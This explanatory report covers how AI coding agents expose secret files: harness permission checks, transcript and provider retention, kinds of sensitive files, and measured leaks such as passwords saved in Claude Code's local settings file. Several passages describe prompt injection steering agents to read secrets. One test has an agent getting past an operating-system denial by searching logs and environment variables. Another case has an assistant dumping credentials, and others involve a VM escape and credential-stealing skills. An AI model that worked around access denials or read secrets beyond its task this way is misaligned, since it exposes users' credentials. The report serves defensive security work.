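# How language models with file access expose sensitive files, and what blocking by path pattern can and cannot prevent

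## What happens when a language model reads a file?

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put a second program, the harness, between the model and the computer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness's job as a cycle in which it sends the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the reply, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the work is finished. A model running in such a cycle is an agent.

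Agents are useful because they can read the actual files instead of relying on a user's description of them. But ordinary software projects also contain secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that give access to anyone who has them. When an agent reads a file containing a secret, the secret becomes part of the text the model is working on. It then reaches the company that runs the model and ends up in log files, and sometimes in published code or with a stranger. Developers often try to prevent this with a blocklist, which names file locations the agent may not open. How much a blocklist can prevent depends on how a file gets from the disk to the model.

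### One read, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a program cannot reach its database. The answer is probably in the program's settings, which many projects keep in a file named `.env`. The name refers to environment variables, the named values that an operating system gives a program when it starts. These values often include database passwords, and the `.env` file stores them between runs.

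1. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to read the file at a certain path. An absolute path starts from the top of the file system (`/home/user/app/.env`). A relative path starts from the folder the program is working in (`./.env`, or `../.env` for the folder above). No copy of the contents exists yet.
2. The harness decides whether the call may run. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". If the harness refuses, the model gets a rejection message in place of the file, and there is still no copy.
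3. A process opens the file. Either the harness does this itself or it starts another program to do it. The operating system checks that the user account behind the process may read the file, then delivers the contents. The first copy now sits in the computer's working memory.
4. The harness adds the contents to the context, the text that the model receives at each step. This is the second copy, and it stays in the conversation after the tool has finished.
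5. The harness sends the context to the model provider, unless the model runs on the user's own machine. Claude Code encrypts the connection, which protects the contents on the way and does nothing about what happens at the far end. The third copy is on the provider's servers.
6. The harness stores a transcript. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. That file is the fourth copy. Some harnesses write it before they contact the provider.

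A blocklist can act only at the check, which happens outside the model. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code enforces the permission rules, so a prompt telling the model to leave `.env` alone affects what the model tries but not what the harness allows. In the May 2026 version, file edits and most shell commands needed the user's approval, but file reads did not. Newer versions start in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

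The path in a request may also differ from the file's real location. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder, so `notes.txt` inside a project may lead to a private key outside it. Following every link and every `..` gives the file's real location, called the resolved path. A sound check needs to test both the requested path and the resolved path against its rules, as Claude Code does.

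According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, each step of the loop gives the model the conversation history, so a file read in the second step goes to the provider again in the third and possibly the thirtieth. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary, but the summary keeps key code snippets and could also keep a password.

Anthropic warns that if a tool in Claude Code reads a value from a `.env` file, that value is saved in a local transcript. The transcripts are not encrypted on disk and are protected only by operating-system file permissions. Claude Code normally deletes them after 30 days. Users can shorten that to one day or turn transcripts off, but sessions from the desktop app are kept indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex has a similar folder for its logs and also keeps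 a history file unless its history setting is off.

Deleting the original `.env` file does not remove other copies of its contents. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the change. A heap snapshot, which is a dump of the program's memory saved for debugging, contains the whole conversation and any credentials the process held. Neither the automatic clean-up nor the command for purging a project removes heap snapshots.

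### Why the agent can open the file

Operating systems grant file access to user accounts. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it and has that account's permissions, as does any program it starts. This is tolerable for a word processor, which mostly opens the files its user picks. An agent's process has the same permissions, and Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." But with an agent, a model picks the files instead of the user.

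Claude Code narrows this somewhat, because its file tools work by default in the folder where the user launched it and need permission to go elsewhere. But the harness enforces this limit, and a script that the agent writes and runs can open any file the user can open, unless a sandbox (limits enforced on a process from outside it) stops it.

When a model reads a secrets file, the tool returns plain text, as it does for any other project file, with no label to show that the owner wants it private. The file sits beside the code and may be the most relevant file in the folder for a question about a database connection. An entry in `.gitignore` keeps a file out of the project's shared history but does not stop a program from reading it. The model can also see the file's contents without the user mentioning the file. Claude Code is designed to work out which files a task needs, and a text search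 across a project can return a line from `.env` because the line contains the word "database".

A model may well recognise the name `.env` and avoid reading the file, but a user should not rely on this tendency as a control. Anthropic cautions that instructions from early in a long conversation can get lost when Claude Code summarises it, so even an explicit instruction to avoid the file can disappear.

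The model may also open a file because an outsider prompted it to. In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material the model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. Joshi therefore has the harness treat web content, project files and other agents' messages only as data until the permission layer allows otherwise. The model has the same inherited permissions whoever prompted the read.

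### Three arrangements

What an agent can reach depends on where its tools run and whose account they run under.

A coding agent on a personal computer has the widest access to one person's data. It can read the project, and through shell commands it may be able to read everything else the user can, including keys for other projects and the environment variables of the terminal it started in. Some products restrict these commands by default. For example, OpenAI turns off network access for commands that Codex runs on the user's machine. This makes it harder for a command to send a file elsewhere, but the harness still sends the model's context, including any file contents in it, to the provider.

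Users can give the agent more tools by connecting it to MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server may run on the same computer as the agent or belong to another company, and it may hold its own passwords for a database or an email account. OpenAI notes that data sent to a remote MCP server is subject to that server's retention policy.

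A chatbot that runs code in its provider's disposable container has much more restricted file access. The container is an isolated workspace with its own files, so code inside it can read what the user uploaded and what earlier code produced, but cannot reach the user's disk. The usual mistake is uploading too much, such as a compressed project folder that contains a forgotten `.env`. Providers also differ in how long they keep container data. OpenAI deletes it when the container expires or is deleted, while Anthropic may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

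Cloud coding agents are an intermediate case between agents on a laptop and agents in a container. Claude Code on the web copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The copy includes secrets that someone once committed, but not an uncommitted `.env` on the developer's laptop. The user's GitHub login also stays outside the machine, where a proxy handles it, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

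The third arrangement is a chatbot built into a company's server, perhaps to answer customers' questions. Anthropic sells a kit for embedding Claude Code's loop in other software like this. The chatbot's tools run under the server's account, which may be able to read the application's settings, its database password and files that other customers have uploaded. On a laptop, the person asking usually owns the files, but here any website visitor may be able to make requests that run with the company's permissions. An attacker might not need to hide instructions in a document, because anyone can type into the chat box.

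### What the providers store and train on

The provider may keep its copy of the file for as long as the account's terms allow. Whether it may train on that copy depends mainly on whether the account is personal or business. Anthropic trains on sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions, if the user's model-improvement setting is on. It does not train on commercial customers' code and prompts unless the customer chooses to provide them. OpenAI may train on what individuals put into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and by default does not train on business or API content, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex has a separate control for training on full environments, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it.

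GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context from users of its coding assistant, Copilot, on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. This moved Copilot closer to OpenAI's position. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt. GitHub says it does not train on stored private repositories, but it can train on material from them that reaches Copilot as input. That would seem to include a secrets file in the context. GitHub applies filters meant to detect and remove sensitive data, but how much they help is unknown.

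Providers mostly store data for about 30 days, but some storage periods are much longer. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from personal accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gave API customers a general limit of 30 days. Its newer *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends that requirement to most customers who had arranged for no storage. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and its Responses API stores response data for at least 30 days by default.

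An old secret could survive under exceptions to the usual deletion deadlines. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. When a company can access its staff's local session transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, they are kept for six years by default. OpenAI must keep data past its deadlines when the law requires it, as it acknowledged when The New York Times demanded user records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning off the training setting keeps old and new sessions out of future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models.

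### Exposure and exfiltration

Exposure happens when a secret or protected file reaches any place its owner did not intend, and the model's context is the first such place. Exfiltration happens when the exposed contents go to an outside party. If an agent reads a database password in `.env`, fixes a connection problem and stops, it has exposed the password without exfiltrating it. Routinely sending the conversation to the model provider also counts as exposure, since the user chose that company to process it. Posting the password to a public repository or sending it to an attacker's server is exfiltration.

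Doing nothing about an exposure is somewhat defensible when no outsider seems to have been involved, because the chance that any particular password leaks from a provider's storage is probably small. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains for its most capable models, and the few approved reviewers leave a record each time they open one.

Once a model has read a file containing a password, the owner cannot check every copy of the password. It also works for anyone who has it, so a thief's login can look exactly like the owner's. While the password remains in the context, the model may repeat it in a configuration file or a command an hour later, or a prompt injection in the next web page may get the model to reveal it. Checking file access at that point cannot prevent this, because the model no longer needs to open the file.

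The safe response is to rotate the secret, which means issuing a new value and cancelling the old one. Every copy of the old value then stops working at once, including the ones nobody has found. This may not be worth the trouble for the password of a throwaway test database on a laptop. But if the secret gives access to a live service or other people's data, a few minutes of work is small compared with the possible loss, and waiting for proof of theft gives a thief time to use it.

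## Which files are sensitive, and what does each give away?

Developers need to know what someone could do with each kind of file to decide which files to block, or which secrets to rotate after a leak. A private key for SSH, the usual command-line tool for logging in to another computer, can be enough by itself to get into a server, while a list of user accounts mostly helps an attacker who has some other way in. The table gives typical locations on Linux and macOS, where `~` stands for the user's home folder.

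| Category | Typical locations | Contents | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project secrets files | `.env`, `.env.local`, `.env.production`, files ending in `.pem` or `.key` | Database passwords, keys for online services, signing keys | Log in to the services the project uses, including live ones |
| Login stores | `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.kube/config` | SSH keys and logins for cloud accounts, package registries, containers and server clusters | Act as the user on those systems, or publish a tampered package under the user's name |
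| Operating-system files | `/etc/passwd`, `/etc/shadow`, `/proc` | Account names, password hashes, details of running processes | Plan a further attack, guess passwords, or find secrets in a process's environment variables |
| Application configuration | `settings.py`, `config.yml`, `wp-config.php` | Database addresses, often with passwords | Open the application's database and read its customers' data |
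| Browser and wallet stores | Browser profile folders, `wallet.dat` | Saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency keys | Take over accounts, or move money that the owner cannot get back |
| Shell history, logs and backups | `~/.bash_history`, `/var/log`, `.bak` files, database dumps | Passwords typed into commands, error details, old copies of files | Use secrets that the owner believes are gone |
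| Version-control history | `.git` | Past versions of every committed file | Recover secrets that someone deleted from the current version |
| Files that agents create | `~/.claude`, `~/.codex`, `.mcp.json`, `CLAUDE.md` | Saved permissions, tool-server logins, transcripts, notes | Log in to connected services, or see what earlier sessions read |

Linux keeps password hashes in `/etc/shadow`, which normally only the administrator can read. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that the system uses to check logins. An attacker who has the hash still needs to find the password by testing guesses. Despite its name, `/etc/passwd` contains no passwords on most modern systems, and every account can read it.

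Thieves seem to favour files that store login credentials. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that spread in July 2026 through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. The campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-registry tokens from developers' computers and build servers. Many such credentials work immediately from any computer. A browser's saved passwords usually take more effort to use, because most browsers encrypt them with a key stored elsewhere.

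The same secret may also be in several of these places. In one test in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a user asked an agent running GPT-5.4 for a value in a file that only the administrator could read. The operating system denied the agent access. The agent then searched the machine's logs and environment variables and found the command that had created the file, which included the value. The environment variables also contained an OpenAI API key unrelated to the request.

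Version-control history can also expose sensitive files. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists fifteen ways for a protected file to reach an agent's context, and one is to ask the version-control tool for an earlier revision of the file. The tool reads that revision from its own store, so the file's current location does not matter. A password that was committed and later deleted therefore remains available to anyone who can read the repository.

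Application configuration files are hard to list in advance because secrets end up in files not meant for them. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), AI-generated code often contains placeholder credentials and still compiles and runs. A developer may replace a placeholder with a real credential to get the program working and leave it in the code.

A file can become sensitive without changing. Google had told developers to put keys for services such as Maps directly in their web pages, where any visitor could read them. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules* reported that when someone turned on Google's Gemini API for a project, the project's existing keys could gain access to it, including to uploaded files. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key being stolen. The Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys of the old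 type on 19 June 2026 (Truffle Security, 2026). A list of sensitive files that was correct before Gemini would have missed files containing these keys, which is a reason to review such lists when a service changes what its keys can do.

### Secrets known by place and by name

Joshi distinguishes secrets by place, which are in fixed login folders outside any project, such as `~/.ssh`, from secrets by name, which are in files such as `.env` or `server.key`. These files can be in any folder, and a harness can recognise them only by their names.

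The login folders are easier to protect. There are few of them, their locations are well known, and a coding task almost never requires the model to read a private key. Joshi argues that a harness with a sandbox should hide these folders from commands and from its own file tools in every mode, although he found that his own harness did not. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to list their login folders themselves.

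Hiding the folders breaks some commands. A sandboxed command that logs in to a server with an SSH key will fail if it cannot read the key. Some tools also mix credentials with ordinary settings. GitHub's command-line tool can store its login token in its configuration file, and Joshi found that hiding the version-control tool's global configuration made every call to that tool fail. He suggests hiding only the credential part of such a file, or leaving the file readable but preventing changes to it.

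Secret files identified by name, such as `.env`, are harder to handle because they are also ordinary project files. An application may need `.env` to start, its tests may read it, and the developer may want the agent to debug a setting in it. Blocking the file stops some of this work, but if the harness allows access, a prompt injection can make the agent read it. Joshi leaves this choice to the builder of the harness, and no answer seems right for every project. Blocking is probably better when `.env` contains live passwords, while a file with throwaway test values may as well stay readable.

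A file's name is also an unreliable guide to its contents. Joshi lists backup copies among the files that rules commonly miss, since a rule for `.env` may not match `.env.bak` or a copy whose name ends in "(1)". A broad rule can also block harmless files such as `.env.example`, which many projects include to show new developers which settings they need. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises putting only the names of the variables in that file, never their values, so that an agent can learn what the settings are called without seeing a password. The handbook describes `.env` itself as a convenience for developers that does not serve as a security boundary.

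Environment variables have no file of their own, so a rule about files does not cover them. Joshi's approach removes from every command's environment any variable whose name suggests it holds a secret, and requires explicit approval before a tool gets a token it needs.

### Files that agents create

Agents add sensitive files that a blocklist written before the agent was installed will not include. One is the configuration file for MCP servers, which often has to contain login credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials. Just over half of the servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which tend to keep working until someone cancels them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a login standard that can issue shorter-lived tokens with narrower permissions. Switching to OAuth limits what a thief can do with a stolen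 token, but the client stores OAuth tokens too, as *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, so they can still be stolen.

The agent's login to its own provider is also sensitive. Claude Code stores credentials in `.credentials.json` in its settings folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collects reports of problems with coding agents, includes a case where a program could not use the operating system's encrypted password store and switched to a plain-text file without telling the user. Other accounts on the computer may have been able to read that file. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, has a category for credential leaks that covers secrets in insecure locations and in the program's output.

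Transcripts may be the most revealing of these files because they record what the agent read across many sessions, including the contents of files that have since been blocked. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, leaves session transcripts out of its data because the repository contains private personal records. Transcripts need at least as much protection as the most sensitive file the agent has read.

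Saved permissions mostly show an attacker which commands the agent can run without asking. But some harnesses save the exact text of a command when the user chooses "always allow", so any password in the command ends up in the settings file.

Many agents also keep memory files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which they load at the start of each session, and handover notes that record where the last session stopped. These files are meant for instructions and progress reports, but an agent that has just fixed a database connection could easily copy the connection details, including the password, into its notes. Teams often commit memory files to a shared repository, so the password could be exposed to everyone who can read that repository.

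### Container files and host files

A file's value also depends on which machine it is on. On a company's production server, `/etc/passwd` shows which accounts exist, where their home folders are and often what software is installed. An attacker can use this to choose what to read next, and a successful read proves that the application will open files outside its own folder. In a disposable container, the same file may list only the default accounts that come with every copy of the system.

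People regularly mistake access to a sandbox's files for a security flaw. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) describes one example. Figueroa, who manages AI bug-bounty programs at Mozilla, was working on Python code with ChatGPT when it returned an error about a missing directory. He asked it to list its files and got the folders of a Linux system, including one with "internal" in its name. He could also upload, move and run files there. He hoped to claim a reward for finding a security flaw, but then read OpenAI's rules, which describe running code in the Python sandbox as "an intended product feature" and exclude it from rewards.

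According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, an OpenAI representative repeated that the company did not consider this a vulnerability and said Figueroa's research contained "technical inaccuracies". Figueroa called it a design flaw, because details of the container might help someone escape from it. When the same argument came up earlier over *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, someone who claimed to have helped build the feature replied that there was "nothing private or sensitive there" and compared the container to a rented cloud computer.

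OpenAI's position is reasonable for files that came with the container. By January 2026 the developer Simon Willison was describing shell commands as an ordinary ChatGPT feature, with general internet access from the container blocked. OpenAI's bounty rules publish the version of the container's kernel, the core of its operating system, so that researchers can tell whether they are still inside. The leak detector in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) treats kernel versions and almost all system files as sensitive. It would mostly raise false alarms in ChatGPT's container, though its approach may be sensible on a company's own server.

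When someone builds a custom version of ChatGPT and uploads documents for it to consult, its users can download those documents if the code feature is on. OpenAI warns builders about this, but Figueroa told Dark Reading that people had uploaded their organisations' confidential material without realising that others could get it. Providers can also put the wrong files in a container. In *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, Carta (2025) describes finding Google code in Gemini's container. Google's security team had approved that code for exposure, but the container also held internal definitions of the categories Google uses to classify user data.

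Sandbox makers treat unauthorized access to the host, the machine that runs the containers, as a security failure. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts reading the host's files as a leak unless the sandbox was supposed to see them. Vercel, a cloud company, pays researchers who reach the host or another customer's sandbox, but not those who reach only the operating system inside their own sandbox.

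This distinction disappears if the sandbox shares the host's disk. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI showed that Anthropic's Cowork agent could get out of its virtual machine on a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to use its connection to the Mac's file system, but a flaw in Linux let the agent become that administrator. The agent could then read the Mac's SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, though the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Before treating a container's files as harmless, a user should therefore check which host folders the container can access and what anyone has uploaded to it.

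### Files that are dangerous to change

An attacker can do more damage by changing some files than by reading them, because another program will run or follow what they contain. A shell startup file such as `~/.bashrc` lists commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. If a prompt injection gets an agent to add a line, the user's terminal later runs that line with the user's full permissions. Similarly, repository hooks are scripts in the `.git` folder that Git runs at set moments, such as before each commit. Joshi warns that a sandbox may control the command that writes such a file but not what happens when the file runs.

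The agent's own settings are at least as risky. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. The sandbox normally lets commands write anywhere in the project folder, but it blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, skills and MCP configuration, as well as shell startup files, editor settings, and the hooks and configuration in `.git`. A user cannot exempt any of these paths with an allow rule, and would have to turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions to remove the protection.

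Protecting the settings file may not be enough if that file names a script stored elsewhere. A harness might check that its list of approved hooks is unaltered but not check the scripts on that list, so anyone who can edit one of those scripts can change what an approved hook does. Joshi considers this an unsolved problem.

Memory files are a milder case, since they influence the model without running anything themselves. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested whether a malicious memory file could make agents write insecure code. For each of 12 types of software weakness, they wrote one file that presented removing safety checks as good engineering and another that demanded it. They ran the agents Claude Code and OpenCode on 36 programming tasks with and without the files. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points,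 with no consistent pattern.

This suggests that a bad memory file does not reliably lead to insecure code. But the experiment did not test whether such a file could get an agent to open a secrets file, and a model may be less likely to catch that request than a visible flaw in its code. The agents also differed sharply in what they told the developer about the file's influence. Agents are supposed to update memory files, so blocking all changes would defeat the files' purpose. Teams should instead review those changes as carefully as changes to code.

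## How do secrets leak when nobody is attacking, and how often?

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The token was in an environment configuration file, along with production passwords, a login token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

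Then the assistant started on a fresh copy of the project that did not have the file, and it listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them." TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported the case, which the security company NordLayer had observed with its own monitoring product.

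This is one case, from a company that sells a remedy, but the mistake seems easy to make. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer said engineers frequently tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. He also said agents do not retain rules between sessions, so a warning in the first week does not help in the second unless someone adds it to the project's instructions. In this case, the assistant was following the project's instructions when it read the file. If the GitLab token had been in its own file, the other credentials would not have appeared in those ten reads, but they would still have appeared in the list of environment variables.

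### Ordinary routes into the context

Secrets leak most simply when an agent opens a settings file to fix a fault, as in the first section. A file tool usually returns the whole file, so a question about one setting exposes all the others. The user may not need to ask anything. In *From .env to Leakage*, Goldberg describes Claude Code loading secrets from `.env` automatically, and mentions incidents involving a customer and the chief executive of his own security company.

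A text search that happens to match a line in `.env` exposes less at a time but is harder to notice, because a user skimming the results could easily miss one line with a password among forty harmless ones.

Programs also print secrets. When a program cannot find a setting, developers often print all of its environment variables, and an agent may do the same. Some programs print their settings when they crash. All of this output goes back to the model.

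Users sometimes put the secret into the context themselves. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) gives the example of a developer who pastes a key into a prompt while debugging. Restrictions can also lead people to create new secrets. In a second case from NordLayer, an employee who could not reach some internal documentation through the company's approved MCP connection asked the assistant whether an API token would work instead. The token worked, and the company then had another credential to protect, outside the approved connection.

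### Tools that print secrets

A line of code that prints a token used to be a minor mistake, because the token normally appeared only on the developer's screen or in a local log. When an agent runs the same code, the token goes into the model's context and on to the provider.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common such mistakes are in agent skills. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on a large marketplace, and searched the code and descriptions for credentials. They then ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and three reviewers classified the results.

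The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked because the developer was careless, and the other 83 were malicious, which the next section covers. Printed debugging messages accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerability issues. In 107 skills, the developer had written a credential into the skill itself, where anyone who downloaded it could read it. Developers have since fixed 91.6% of these cases, but some of the removed credentials survive in forks, other people's copies of a repository.

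MCP servers can leak secrets in the same way. If a server's code fails while holding a login token, the error message returned to the model may include the token. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* that the secret then leaves the computer even though nothing in the server's code sends it anywhere. A reviewer looking for suspicious network requests would find none.

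Yan and colleagues built a program that reads a server's code and traces whether a sensitive value could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool result. It found at least one such path in 1,317 of 10,655 servers, or 12.4%. The rate was above 10% in each of the five programming languages they studied and highest in Java, at 19.1%.

The 12.4% figure probably overstates the share of servers that leak secrets. It counts email addresses and phone numbers as sensitive, and credentials made up only 56% of the sensitive items in the servers. The program also did not run the servers, so it may have flagged code paths that no real request follows. Chen and colleagues' first filter also examined code without running it, and only about one in six of the 3,156 skills it kept had a confirmed leak. Yan and colleagues trace data more thoroughly than that filter did, so a larger share of their cases may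 be real.

### The saved-command leak

The most closely studied accidental leak comes from how Claude Code saves permissions. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing that command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. When the rule records the exact command, it includes any password in the command as plain text. iTnews reported that the security company Apiiro reproduced the leak with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model.

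The file is supposed to stay on one computer. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists it as the local settings file, separate from the project's `.claude/settings.json`. When Claude Code creates the local file, it adds it to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this list stays on the developer's laptop. Claude Code does not add the file to the project's own ignore list, `.gitignore`, which everyone who copies the project receives.

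The file can still be published in several ways. The personal list does not cover a copy of the project on another machine or a folder that becomes a repository later, according to Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The list also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed, because Git continues to track it.

The agent may also commit the file. Apiiro found secrets in this settings file in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them, a commit that changed it listed Claude as a co-author. A developer may have asked Claude to commit everything in the folder, so this does not show that the model picked out the settings file for publication.

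Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. About 1.1% of the copies (1,122) contained at least one secret, and Apiiro found 1,379 distinct secrets in total. More than a third of these secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for the database service Supabase. The others included 43 SSH logins for public servers (some for the administrator's account), 42 tokens for code-hosting and package services, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

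The total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when the search also covered older versions of the file, the settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. Most of the exposed local settings files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro identified 63 affected organisations. One, a database company, had published a management key for its own cloud service, and another had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

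Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. Some of the others may be old or belong to test systems.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saved. He said his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. He recommended auto mode, the newer mode with a classifier, over permission rules. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode, he answered, "Yeah good catch." He also argued that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand, since Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it.

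GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, published evidence against this on 9 November. Infobae reported that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases and found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes. So many people are very unlikely to have typed such rules themselves. Cherny may still be right that people committed many of the files by hand, but Apiiro's co-author figure suggests that Claude Code was involved in about half of the affected repositories.

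GitGuardian also found many more credentials than Apiiro did, with 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories. The two results are compatible, because GitGuardian counted everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, while Apiiro's main count covered files that were still public. GitGuardian also tested the credentials, and 5,343 of them (17%) worked when it detected them. The true share may be higher, because a company usually cannot test a database password without logging in to someone else's database.

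New leaks of this kind peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian said it did not know why. One guess is that newer versions of Claude Code ask for permission less often, so users save fewer commands.

The file also leaks by routes other than Git. In April, Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reported finding it in packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of the copies in these packages, 33 (roughly one in thirteen) contained credentials. That rate is much higher than Apiiro's 1.1%, but 33 files are too few to show that npm is generally worse. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-to-run software. A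 single token was in 559 versions of one image, and deleting the file from the project would not have removed the token from any of them.

Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held and only then cleaning up the repository, since old versions and other people's copies keep the secrets. The next step is to stop tracking the file and add it to the project's own `.gitignore`. GitLab's paying customers can also reject any upload that adds a file with that name, but the rule doesn't block changes to a copy the repository already tracks.

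These steps keep the file private but do not stop Claude Code from saving passwords in it. To prevent that, Apiiro recommends referring to the password through an environment variable, so that the saved rule contains the variable's name instead of its value. It also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, such as "any command that starts with `npm test`". Such a pattern contains no password, but it also allows commands the user has not seen. Using environment variables is the better habit because it does not require broader approval.

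### What secret scanners miss

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. Many companies give their keys a recognisable prefix, which makes those keys easy to find. For other values, some scanners measure how random the text is, using a quantity called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each distinct character's share of the text, and the sum covers all distinct characters. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. A text of n characters cannot score above log₂ n, so an eight-character password cannot score more than 3, however random it is. A scanner that relies on entropy alone must either set its threshold low enough to flag many ordinary words or miss short passwords.

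Saved commands often contain passwords that secret scanners miss. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files in which it had found secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%), TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and both missed 215. Only 300 files set off both scanners, so together they caught 81% of the files, far more than either did alone. According to Apiiro, the scanners mostly missed passwords typed after a command's password option, because these look like ordinary words.

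Even 81% may be too high. Apiiro counted a file as flagged even if the scanner had missed some of the secrets in it. The 1,122 files also include only those in which Apiiro's own method found something, so the figures leave out any password that all three methods missed. Apiiro sells security software and has a reason to show that free scanners fall short, but its explanation of the misses is convincing.

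Hush Security examined about 82,000 MCP configuration files on public GitHub and found a similar problem, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. In 12% of the places where a credential belonged, the file contained the credential itself instead of a reference to it. Of these credentials, 55% were not in a format that identified the company that issued them.

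An ignore list is less useful here than for Claude Code's local settings, because teams often commit MCP configuration on purpose so that everyone gets the same tools. Teams can instead keep the file and replace the secret with a reference. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials, and found 243 where someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history. About a quarter of the hardcoded credentials were of types that give broad access and never expire. Hush did not try to use any of them, so their owners may have already revoked some.

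Scanners can also run before the secret reaches the model. GitGuardian offers one that works inside Claude Code and other coding tools. It checks the user's prompt before the tool sends it, and checks commands, file reads and MCP calls before they run. If it finds a secret, it blocks the action. It also checks the output afterwards, but can then only notify the user.

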